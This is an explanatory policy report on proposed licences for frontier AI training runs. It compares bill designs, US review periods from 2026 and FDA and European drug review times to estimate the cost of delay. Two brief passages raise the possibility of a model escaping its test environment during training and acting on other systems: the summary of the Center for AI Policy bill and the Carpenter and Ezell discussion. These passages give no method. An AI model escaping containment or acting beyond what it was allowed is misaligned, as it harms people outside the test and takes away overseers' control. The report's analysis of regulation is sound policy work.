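# Review times and the cost of delay in licensing frontier AI training

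## What would a training licence hold up, and how fast do frontier models appear?

A training licence is official permission that an AI developer would need before starting a training run above a set size. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially extends its abilities. Proposals for such licences target frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They mostly identify these models by a compute threshold, which is a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic on a chip. A run that will use more than that number would need a licence.

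No government is known to license training runs. Where officials do examine frontier models, they do so after training and before outsiders get access, a practice known as pre-release review. By then the developer has paid for the computation, knows roughly what the model can do, and can often keep using it in-house while it waits. A training licence would instead delay the training itself. The reviewer would have no model to test and would have to judge a plan and a forecast, while the developer might have a very expensive set of chips ready for the run.

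The usual reason for requiring a licence before training is theft. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, points out that a rival country could steal a frontier model trained in a data centre with weak security, and refusing a release permit afterwards would not get it back. Smith also describes a compromise in which the developer needs a licence only to deploy, but must then show that it trained the model safely and securely. This adds no wait before training, but a regulator could find fault months later with a run that would be expensive to repeat.

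### Three designs

The most detailed of the designs comes from Salvador, whose *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. It covers models that a developer plans to train on more than 10^26 FLOP, a figure taken from a 2023 US executive order and one that no model had passed at the time. The developer first reports how much computation it intends to use. If the plan is over the threshold, it files an application with five parts:

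- the model's architecture, training data and planned uses;
- a timeline for the run, with the number of operations for each stage;
- predictions of how well the model will score at intermediate points, with tolerance ranges;
- safety measures during training;
- the security of the data centres.

A board of officials and independent experts checks all this and, if satisfied, grants a Training Authorization. The board can still stop the training if the model reaches state-of-the-art performance a third of the way through and is expected to improve a lot more. Releasing the model requires separate permission, which is decided after the developer has tested the finished model against a list of requirements. The authorization is therefore one of several possible sources of delay.

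A second design comes from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington research and advocacy group, whose *Release* (2024) offered Congress a template bill. *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause reading by the blogger thezvi, finds four separate permits for "high-concern" systems, covering hardware, training, holding the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. Officials would score a training application on factors including the maximum capabilities intended, the developer's theory of how those capabilities will develop, a ceiling on computation, and protection against the model escaping during training. Low-risk specialised systems would have a short form. thezvi's main worry is that a developer would assemble costly resources, try to score well on every count, and then hope for permission without knowing what would decide the outcome.

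The Center's later bill seems to have moved the permit requirement from training to deployment. The announcement by the Center for AI Policy (2025) describes deployment permits that follow an independent audit, with an exemption for developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. It mentions no separate permit to train.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, sets the threshold for a training licence at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Salvador's figure. Applicants would have to submit detailed plans for managing the risks of both development and deployment, including how to shut a system down. The paper also proposes a licence for applications built on a licensed model and another for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second. A site running at exactly that speed without a break would need about three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the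 data-centre licence would cover many sites that could never complete a frontier run in a useful time.

All of these designs ask for forecasts from the developer. That largely settles where in a project the licence has to fall.

### From plan to release

A frontier project goes through roughly these steps, though in practice they overlap:

1. The developer buys chips or rents them from a cloud company, usually thousands of them in one cluster.
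2. Engineers try out changes to the design and the data in small trial runs. Performance tends to improve predictably with computation, so small runs help to forecast a large one.
3. In the main training run, or pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. The result is a base model.
4. The developer fine-tunes the base model, in large part by reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards the attempts that succeed, and training adjusts the model towards them.
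5. Staff and outside testers look for dangerous abilities and for ways around the safeguards.
6. The developer releases the model, through a website, through a programming interface for other firms, or as a file that anyone can download.

A training licence would fall between steps 2 and 3. It could hardly come sooner, because the developer needs the trial runs to settle the design and support its predictions. The trial runs would normally stay under the threshold and so not need a licence.

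How long a licence delays a training run depends on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date. Suppose the chips will be ready on 1 June. A review that ends on 20 May causes no delay, while one that ends on 1 August delays the project by two months, although the developer could use the chips for other work in the meantime, such as smaller experiments or serving customers. Some of the review can also happen early. *Certified Safe* would have the developer consult the regulator informally while the design is still open, and would let data centres obtain security certification in advance for any run up to a given level. The capability forecasts are harder to bring forward because they rest on a design that is still changing.

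How long the steps take is less certain than their order. Salvador wrote in 2024 that frontier training typically lasts several months. Under the design, the regulator and developer draw up the release tests during training, so this work need not add time. Developers seldom publish how long the other steps take, and the industry moves faster now than it did when the 2024 figures were written.

### How often frontier models appear

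In 2024 Salvador estimated the release cycle, the time between a developer's successive frontier models, at about one to two years. OpenAI's releases of GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023 fitted that estimate reasonably well.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, counted 17 changes in which model was most capable between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. Because the count covers all developers, these changes come faster than any one company's releases. Still, a developer that waits seven weeks for permission has waited about as long as a leading model typically keeps its lead.

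Anthropic's models show the pace at one company. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (the safety report that accompanies them) dates from 9 June 2026. ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests, published results for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. 9to5Mac reported the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Reuters reported that of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. These dates are 45, 39 and 21 days apart. Fable and Opus are separate lines, so it is fairer to measure the interval within each line, which is 84 days from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and 60 days from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

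If a main training run still takes several months, releases this close together can't each come from a new run started after the previous release. Either the company has several runs going at once or some of the models share a base, and probably both are true. The name Fable 5.1 suggests an update of Fable 5, though a version number isn't proof of how a company trained a model.

### Why releases are a poor guide to licence applications

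Release dates are easy to collect, but under most licence designs, counting them would overstate how many times a year a developer would have to apply. One base model can yield a first release, an improved version after more reinforcement learning, and a smaller, cheaper version.

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and releases it in March. It then adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning for a June release, and the same amount again for a September release. If the law counts each training run separately, the developer needs one application under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and three under ControlAI's threshold of 10^25. If the law counts all the computation that has gone into a model, the June and September versions exceed either threshold before their extra training begins, and the number of applications depends on how large a change has to be before it needs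 new permission.

Proposals tend to add up the computation used across a model's development. The threshold in *Certified Safe* includes all computation for pretraining and fine-tuning, though Salvador expects that small changes to an existing model might not need a full board. The FRONTIER Act, a bill outlined by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), also counts later substantial modifications together with the original run towards its threshold of 10^26 operations.

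Counting releases can also underestimate how many training licences would be needed. Failed runs and models kept inside the company would have needed licences too, but they don't appear in a list of releases.

Reinforcement learning poses a deeper problem because it need not have a clear beginning or end. A developer saves copies of the model during training, adds new kinds of task, changes the scoring, returns to an earlier copy if something has gone wrong, and at some point releases the copy that looks best. Training then continues from there. The developer could defend several start dates for the run behind the next release, and would have reason to choose one that requires no licence application.

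A regulator could define what a training licence covers in a few ways. It could license a compute budget, so that the developer applies again only after using up the approved number of operations. Salvador's timeline works somewhat like this, since it covers pretraining and reinforcement learning in one plan, but it assumes that the developer knows in advance how much reinforcement learning it will do. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would instead require a new training permit whenever the developer adds features that the original permit did not include. thezvi asks what counts as a feature, and on one reading even a new button in the interface might. A third approach would require a new review whenever the model does much better than forecast. This follows the risk more closely than the other two, but the developer could not know in advance when the next review would come.

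Whether a licence covers a whole training programme or a single stage affects delay at least as much as the length of any single review. With one licence for the whole programme, developers wait only once, but the decision relies on forecasts that reach further ahead and are easier to get wrong. Licensing each stage allows better-informed decisions but makes developers wait every few months. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because the largest developers would have to retain a licensed private verifier to assess them continuously, rather than get approval before training starts.

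### The law at the end of 2026

No known regime requires approval before training. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, calls for licensing and independent testing before deployment, arguing that the United States has neither.

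The existing pressure is on release. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. If so, the United States already has an informal check at the end of the development process. Anthropic's draft bill would add a narrow legal check at the same stage. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, and no other federal body could suspend development, deployment or internal use.

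The proposal in Congress closest to a training licence is House bill 10538, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that it would in effect require a permit for work on "advanced" AI, with a new federal department deciding what counts as advanced. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, instead describe a pause on advanced AI development until a new regulator is running and has set its rules and review processes. Under such a law, developers would first have to wait for the regulator to be set up, and a deadline for reviewing applications would not shorten that wait.

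When Wilkins wrote on 11 November 2026, the bill was still a proposal and support from more moderate Democrats was in doubt. It very likely remained a proposal through December. The bill belongs to a Congress that ends in early January 2027, so the incoming Democratic majority would have to reintroduce it.

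## How much time do current AI review schemes and proposals allow?

There are no licensed training runs to study, so the available figures come from schemes and bills for reviewing AI models before release. In the United States, the proposed periods range from 14 to 90 days. They show what officials and companies have been willing to accept, but they are hard to compare because they start and end at different points in a model's life cycle.

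### From 90 days to 30

ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* summarizes the main press reports from May 2026 about a draft executive order on frontier models. Axios reported that developers might have to give the government access to a new model 90 days before its public launch. CNN reported that some of the companies in the talks wanted 14 days.

Officials wanted the time so that the Pentagon could examine models with strong cyber abilities, secure its own systems and warn other organisations about flaws that the models might expose. Testers may need a few weeks to find out what a model can do, but the owners of vulnerable software may need much longer to repair it. The need for repair time is part of the case for 90 days, but it would not apply to a training licence, because there would be no model yet.

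President Donald Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The big changes in the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), were to set the access period at "up to 30 days" and to make participation voluntary. The order kept two other deadlines from the leaked version. Agencies had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, though the Treasury rather than the Pentagon would lead it, and 60 days to decide which models the scheme covers.

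The 30 days in the signed order can't be compared directly with the 90 days in the draft, although 30 looks like a compromise between 14 and 90. The draft's 90 days ended at public launch, while the order's 30 days end when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations such as infrastructure operators that get it early to strengthen their defences. The order doesn't limit how long these partners can have the model before everyone else does. If the government gets access on 1 September, the partners on 1 October and the public on 1 December, the whole process takes 91 days, about as long as under the draft.

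### What the 30 days consist of

Under the framework in Section 3 of the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides this using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

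The order sets an access period of up to 30 days, so a developer that gave the agencies access for one week would still be within its terms. The agencies don't approve or refuse the release, and they don't have to deliver a finding by day 30. The period is therefore not a review clock, which is the official count of days from an accepted application to a decision.

The order sets no time limit for the earlier step of deciding whether a model is covered. A developer that held back a release while the NSA decided could lose weeks that aren't counted in the 30 days.

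It isn't clear that 30 days is long enough, either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress dated 9 July, lists possible gaps in a voluntary scheme: developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The briefing also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and does not specify what resources the technical work would get.

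Section 3(c) is the most relevant clause for training licences. It bars reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing models, so officials can't use this order to require a training licence. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and officials kept, and soon used, whatever powers they had under other laws.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

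The longest known interruption that summer came from export controls, which are unrelated to the 30-day window. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) describes an export control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. The best known of these models was Claude Fable 5. Some accounts give the shutdown's length as eighteen days, perhaps because they leave out the day the suspension began or ended.

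The exact dates of the nineteen-day suspension are uncertain. De Mooy, writing on 5 August, places it in the preceding eight weeks, so it began after about 10 June. The Congressional Research Service mentioned on 9 July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access, so the suspension had begun by then and would have ended by 28 July at the latest.

Unlike a pre-release review, this delay affected a model that Anthropic had already released, so customers who had built products on it lost access without warning. De Mooy objects that the government had not published criteria for switching a model off or a process for restoring it. A developer estimating its possible losses from government action in June would have found the 30-day figure in the order, but no figure for the length of a shutdown like this one.

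OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced milder restrictions. For two weeks, the company released it only to a limited set of organisations. De Mooy puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and notes that nobody has published how they qualify. The length of this gated rollout isn't good evidence that companies got the two weeks some had asked for in May, because the rollout began when the first outsiders received the model, which is when the order's 30 days would end. Any time that officials had the model before then is in addition to the two weeks.

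De Mooy's main complaint about the GPT-5.6 episode is that outsiders could not tell when the review period had started, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it ended. She proposes a maximum period, after which the model would be released by default. Officials who wanted to restrict a model for longer would have to name the law that allowed it and give their reasons.

The framework that might have answered these questions was due on 1 August. On 29 July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and even whether the scheme would be voluntary. A few days later, an official announced that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House then chose to keep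 it secret.

The White House framework for testing AI models was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for its publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies had read the rules in a preview, while most open-source developers had not. This matters for delay as well as fairness, because companies that haven't seen the rules have to guess what evidence to prepare and how to plan a launch around the review.

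On 13 October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. In December the administration moved forward on a separate accord with six companies. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. These milestones concern audits and internal controls, and none sets a time for reviewing a model. At the end of 2026, the only official figure made public was still the "up to 30 days" in the June order.

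### What the blueprints and bills would allow

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed the order, proposes a federal law that would eventually require evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the models and could recommend changes but not block a release. The plan calls for a "defined statutory timeline" but doesn't propose a number of days. If CAISI ran out of time for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The law would also have to define which later versions of a model need a new evaluation.

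The rule for missed deadlines works much like deemed approval, under which an application counts as approved if the reviewer has not decided in time. But CAISI would not approve or reject models. A developer that received a critical evaluation on time could still release the model if it published the findings and its response. CAISI could therefore only delay a release, and the deadline limits that delay.

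In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as the plan, Khan (2026) argues that this arrangement would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. She suggests that a missed deadline could trigger a time-limited extension instead, or that Congress could match CAISI's funding to its workload. Khan regards computing power as a fairly small part of the cost, since testing a model takes much less of it than training one. CAISI would find it harder to hire experts who could earn far more in industry and to get secure facilities for classified work.

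Khan counts about five frontier developers. If each submitted a model every two months, CAISI would receive about 30 a year. It would have two or three models under review at any time if each review took the full 30 days, and seven or eight if each took 90. A well-staffed office could manage that workload, but releases tend to bunch together when companies are racing each other, and a small office could easily miss its deadlines in a busy month.

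Other developers' plans differ on how much power to give the reviewer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a review of up to 30 days. Khan describes Anthropic's framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, as an aviation-style testing regime in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

The clearest example of a review deadline combined with a power to refuse predates all of these. Mitt Romney and four other US senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) that December. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before deploying one, a developer must test it for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, using an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department, and send that office the results. The under secretary in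 charge may open a review and must finish it within 90 days. If the developer has not reduced the risks enough, the under secretary may prohibit deployment.

The 90 days start only once the office accepts the developer's notice. The bill sets no limit on how long acceptance may take, so officials could ask for a better submission before the clock starts. After that, they can request more material, but the bill has no clock stop, so time spent waiting for answers counts towards the deadline.

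A refusal could make the process much longer. The office has five days after a review to announce the result. The developer can then request a second review, which can take another 90 days, plus five for the announcement. Two rounds could take 190 days, not counting the time the developer spends on its new submission. An appeal to the Secretary of Commerce can take another 90 days.

S. 5616 doesn't say what happens if the first 90 days pass without a decision, and it's unclear whether a developer would have to wait that long before deploying a model. The bill requires developers to test the model and notify the office, and it bans deployment of any model the under secretary has prohibited, but it doesn't expressly ban deployment during a review. Unless regulations close this gap, a developer could argue that it was free to release the model the day after giving notice, though it would risk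 a prohibition a few weeks later.

The 22 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no waiting period before release. It would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional emergency order would lapse after at most 45 days and a final order after 90, although the Secretary could renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on the current facts.

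An emergency order can cover development, so it could stop a training run. Such an order would be an exception that the government had to justify, whereas a training licence would make every large run wait until the developer had justified it. The bill does require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop a frontier model, but they don't have to wait for approval. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and developers must renew it at least once a year.

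| Scheme | What it covers | Time allowed | Who may block | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft order, May 2026, as relayed by ITPro | Finished models before public launch | 90 days; some companies wanted 14 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Covered models before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days | Nobody under this order | No decision is due, so no rule |
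| OpenAI blueprint, June 2026 | Most capable models before public release | A legal limit, with no number proposed | Nobody; CAISI only recommends | Developer may release without penalty |
| S. 5616, December 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations before deployment | 90 days from accepted notice; 90 for a second review; 90 for an appeal | Under secretary in the Commerce Department | No rule |
| FRONTIER Act text, July 2026 | Development, deployment or internal use, in emergencies only | No review period; orders last up to 45 days, then up to 90, renewable | Secretary of Commerce | The order lapses |

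### Where the numbers come from

None of these texts estimates how long the reviewer's work would take. Some drafters chose the number of days before the work was defined. S. 5616 would give officials a year after enactment to design the evaluation, but it sets 90 days for reviewing the results. Executive Order 14409 set its 30-day maximum on 2 June and gave the agencies until August to develop the tests.

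S. 5616 also allows 90 days each for a first review, a second review and an appeal, although these are quite different tasks. By the second review the office knows the model and mainly has to check what the developer has changed, so it should need less time. The repeated figure looks more like a drafting convention than an estimate of how long each task takes.

In the bargaining over the executive order, companies and officials started 76 days apart and settled on 30 days within weeks. The public record contains no new evidence about testing time that would explain the change. Thirty days may still be a reasonable choice, since officials probably had some idea of how long they needed to repair government systems, and the companies knew their own launch schedules. A negotiated number can reflect both, but outsiders can't tell how much of it reflects testing time and how much reflects bargaining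 strength.

The companies' resistance to 90 days is easier to understand given how often new models appear. A 14-day review would take up less than a third of the median lead in Epoch AI's count and a 30-day review about three-fifths, while a 90-day review would last nearly twice as long as the lead. A developer releasing models at Anthropic's recent pace could have a successor ready before a 90-day review of its current model ended.

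The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit is the easiest to trace to specific steps. A developer has 10 days after receiving a provisional order to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. These steps can take up to 40 days, leaving five days before the order lapses. Even this limit comes from legal procedure, and technical testing would have to fit into whatever time the procedure leaves.

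The government may already have better evidence. The NSA and CAISI presumably know when they received each model in 2026, when they finished testing it and what they found in the final week that they had missed in the first. De Mooy calls for yearly statistics on the number of models reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Publishing those statistics would do more to settle how long a pre-release review should be than more bargaining would. But soon after the June order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

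Such statistics would be less helpful for training licences, because reviewers would be judging a plan. Some of that work, such as checking a data centre's security, could go faster than testing a finished model. Checking the developer's predictions could well take longer, because reviewers would need to understand the smaller trial runs behind them and perhaps repeat some.

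## What do drug review times show?

Drug licensing is one of the best-documented systems in which companies wait for official permission, and advocates of AI licensing often cite it. US law requires a new drug to pass two reviews by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with very different waiting times.

Before testing a drug on people, a company must send the FDA an application with the results of its animal studies, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first trials. If the agency does not object within 30 days of receiving it, the trials can begin. The FDA can also stop them later with an order called a clinical hold.

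After the trials, the company applies for permission to sell the drug. This time it has to wait for explicit approval and can't go ahead just because the regulator hasn't objected. Approval now typically takes 8 to 12 months.

### Which gate is a training licence like?

A training licence is more like permission to start human trials than permission to sell a drug, because reviewers judge a plan before the main evidence exists. Animal studies are roughly equivalent to an AI developer's small trial runs. Permission to sell is closer to pre-release review of an AI model, because reviewers can examine a finished product.

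The 30-day limit itself may not suit AI training licences. The FDA can accept such a short limit partly because it is allowing so little. A first trial usually enrols 20 to 80 people, who have agreed to take part and whom doctors watch closely. If the drug damages their livers, the trial stops and nobody else gets hurt. The agency also sees the plans for later, larger trials. OncoDaily's *FDA CDER Releases 15th Annual New Drug Therapy Approvals Report for 2025* gives more than 3,000 applications to begin human trials that year and about 12,300 trial protocols, or roughly four protocols per application.

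The wait can also be longer than 30 days. A company can ask for a meeting before it applies, and arranging one can take two months. If the FDA imposes a hold, the company has to respond to the objections and then wait for a reply, which the agency aims to give within 30 days. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the agency received 288 such responses from companies in the previous year and met the target for 91 percent of them.

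The same report covers a less familiar service, the "special protocol assessment", which may better show how long it takes to review a plan. Before starting an important trial, a company can ask the FDA whether the design is good enough for the results to support an approval. The FDA aims to respond within 45 days, and it did so in 102 of 107 cases in fiscal year 2024. Specialists who know a field well can evidently assess a complicated plan in about six weeks. However, some companies had to submit more than once, and each resubmission meant another review.

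Drug review differs most from a training licence in what can go wrong before the product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that a failed drug sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will steal and use it. But a stolen model can be used even if the developer never meant to release it. A model that learns by carrying out tasks on computers might also escape its test environment and act on other systems during training. Either could harm people who never agreed to take part in testing.

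Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some development activities, including large training runs, should need separate approval. If so, reviewers would be judging something much less contained than a first drug trial, and the FDA's 30-day review period would be weak support for giving them only a month. Staged approval suits AI training better. A regulator could approve the first part of a run quickly and review it again at an agreed point, much as *Certified Safe* proposes.

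### How long permission to sell has taken

*Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to block an unsafe drug. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended this to 180 days and required companies to show in clinical trials that a drug worked. Drugs also now needed the FDA's approval before going on sale, so they could no longer be sold just because the agency had missed its deadline.

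Salvador gives a median review time of 32.5 months for 1980, more than five times the 180-day limit, although companies spent some of that time answering the agency's questions. By 2022 the median had fallen to 11 months.

Salvador's source, *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024), covers all 1,355 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1980 to 2022. It reports a median review time of 26.6 months for the years before a 1992 law on fees and 9.9 months for the decade after a further law in 2012. These medians span long periods, so they are roughly consistent with the figure for 1980 but don't confirm it. Citeline's *Consistency, Not Fireworks* (2024) supports the later figure, with a median of 11 months at the FDA's drug centre in both 2022 and 2023.

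Review times fell less steadily than Salvador suggests. A review for emergency physicians, *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, reports a median of 29 months in 1987 and 17 months within two years of the 1992 law. Review times have barely improved in the past decade. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* reports a median of 11.7 months for new drugs approved in 2024, slightly more than the year before. The latest official estimates, for fiscal year 2025, are 8.0 months for priority applications and 12.0 months for standard ones.

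Part of the long-run fall also comes from a change in the mix of drugs. The share of new drugs with at least one special designation or faster route rose from 49 percent before the 1992 law to 74 percent after the 2012 law, according to Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues. The median would therefore have dropped somewhat even if the FDA had reviewed each type of application no faster than before. All these medians also leave out drugs that the FDA never approved, whose makers may have waited years before giving up.

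### What the current targets measure

The FDA's current targets are 6 months for priority review and 10 months for standard review. Priority review is mainly for drugs that promise a significant improvement in treating a serious condition, though a company can also get it with a voucher.

The start of the 6- or 10-month review period depends on the drug. The agency has 60 days after receiving an application to decide whether it is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, or a new biological product such as an antibody, the review period begins after those 60 days, so the company waits about 8 or 12 months from the day it applied. For other new drug applications, such as a new form of an existing medicine, the period begins when the agency receives the application.

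These are target dates, so a drug does not go on sale automatically if the FDA misses one. The agency promises to act on time in at least 90 percent of cases and usually does. In fiscal year 2024, it accepted 40 priority applications for new ingredients and biologics, and it decided 38 of them on time.

Actual review times are close to the targets. In the FDA figures for fiscal years 2016 to 2025, the median for priority applications was 8.0 months in seven of the ten years, which matches the 6-month target plus the 60-day filing period. The median for standard applications was usually just under 12 months, but it rose to 15 months in 2023. The agency attributes the rise partly to a larger share of drugs with new ingredients, many of which also had three-month extensions that bring a 12-month review to 15.

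A drug review seems to take about as long as the FDA and the industry have agreed it should. Reviewers plan their work around the agreed date, so the median review time is weak evidence of how quickly they could have finished or what they would have found with more time. Anyone who cites 8 or 12 months as the time needed to review a drug is largely citing the result of a negotiation, and the periods in the AI proposals seem to come from it too.

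A target also covers only one round of review. If the FDA finds serious problems, it sends the company a "complete response letter", which ends the round without an approval. Suppose a company applies for standard review of a new ingredient, gets this letter after 12 months, and spends six months fixing the problems. The FDA then has two months to consider a minor resubmission or six for a major one. If the resubmission is major and the FDA takes the full six months, the company waits two years in total, even though the FDA has met every target.

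The FDA fairly often sends a complete response letter, which declines to approve an application in its current form. American Action Forum's *Novel Drug and Biologic Development Impacts of Recent FDA Regulatory Efforts* counts 157 of these letters for new drugs and biologics over a decade in which the agency approved an average of just under 56 a year. In fiscal year 2024, by the FDA's preliminary count, 76 percent of priority applications and 68 percent of standard ones were approved in the first round of review.

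### Why reviews got faster

Under the 1992 law, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies began to pay fees for reviews, and the FDA used the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to target dates for its reviews. Congress has renewed the arrangement every five years, each time after the agency negotiated new commitments with the industry.

The FDA's fee for a drug application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to almost $2.4 million in 2016, and companies also paid yearly fees for products and factories. *Certified Safe* puts the FDA's 2024 budget for the safety of medical products at $4.6 billion, of which slightly more than half came from fees.

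The fees, staff and targets arrived together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, describes two studies that partly answer this question. Carpenter and colleagues found that more staff made reviews faster, and that it made no difference whether the money came from companies or taxpayers. They also found no sign that large or politically active companies gained more from the law than others. Olson found that reviews took longer when the agency had more work, even after the law increased its resources.

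So user fees probably worked by paying for reviewers, and Congress could have achieved much the same effect with ordinary public money. That matters because fees have a political drawback. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, which argues for reform of the FDA, links the series of fee laws to a more cooperative relationship between the agency and the companies it regulates.

Neither study establishes what effect the target dates had. Approval times cluster around the targets, which suggests that the targets had some effect, perhaps by keeping applications from sitting untouched for months. But a date alone is unlikely to have been enough, since the 180-day limit had already been in force for thirty years by 1992.

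Recent evidence on the staffing explanation is less clear. The FDA lost many employees in 2025, yet The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* reports that most approvals still came within the usual 6 to 10 months. This is weak evidence against the earlier findings because reviewers had already begun work on many of those applications before the losses, and an agency can protect its deadlines for a while by neglecting other tasks.

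This history weakens one of Salvador's arguments about AI. *Certified Safe* cites the fall in drug review times as a reason to expect that an AI regulator would become much more efficient with experience. Experience may well have helped the FDA, but the agency already had decades of it in the 1980s, when the median review still took more than two years. The big improvement came with the money and the new staff. An AI office that started small and relied on experience to speed up its reviews could wait a long time. It would do better to hire enough reviewers at the start, although that is difficult.

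### Europe stops the clock

In the European Union, companies apply to the European Medicines Agency for approval of most innovative drugs. The agency's expert committee has 210 days to give an opinion, and the European Commission then has up to 67 days to turn the opinion into a legal decision. The total is 277 days, or about nine months.

The committee's 210 days exclude the time the company spends answering questions. By day 120 the committee normally sends a list of questions and stops the clock. The company usually gets three months to reply and can ask for more. When it replies, the clock restarts at day 121. If problems remain around day 180, the committee can stop the clock again, generally for a shorter period.

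*Changes in the Review Period of Drug Application and a Drug Lag*, a survey of the drug industry in South Korea, cites median review times for 2020 of 426 days in the EU and 244 days in the United States. The European figure is 149 days longer than the official periods combined. Clock stops and the checks on an application before the clock first starts probably explain most of the difference.

| Permission or advice | Time allowed | When the clock starts | If the time runs out |
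|---|---|---|---|
| Start human trials, US | 30 days | FDA receives the application | Trials can begin |
| Advice on a trial design, US | 45 days | FDA receives the request | FDA misses a target |
| Sell a new active ingredient, US | 6 months priority, 10 months standard | After the 60-day filing period | FDA misses a target; no approval |
| Sell other new drugs, US | 6 months priority, 10 months standard | FDA receives the application | FDA misses a target; no approval |
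| Sell a drug, EU | 210 days plus up to 67 | EMA has accepted the application; stops for questions | No approval |

Clock stops are reasonable, because without them a company could answer slowly and leave reviewers no time to read the reply. But they also let reviewers gain time by asking another question, so the company can't rely on the official review time to predict when it will get a decision. If a training licence had a 60-day review clock and unlimited stops, reviewers could hold up a run for six months without missing their deadline. The delay that matters to the developer is the total number of calendar days, including the stops.

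Clock stops may not be the only reason for the transatlantic gap. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* summarizes interviews in which regulators from both agencies attributed their differing decisions partly to the FDA's greater willingness to take risks for earlier access.

### The drug lag

In the 1970s, critics complained that new drugs reached the United States later than other countries. *Introduction of New Therapeutic Drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), by the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell, compared the drugs that entered the two markets from 1962 to 1971. Drugs sold in both countries tended to reach Britain first, and nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Wardell called this the drug lag, and he and others argued that it killed patients whom drugs already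 on sale abroad could have saved.

Deaths from delaying a good drug are hard to see because the patients die of their illness, and few people connect the death with the delay. When the FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and the agency gets the blame. Critics conclude that officials will be too cautious even if they mean well. An AI regulator would face the same lopsided incentives.

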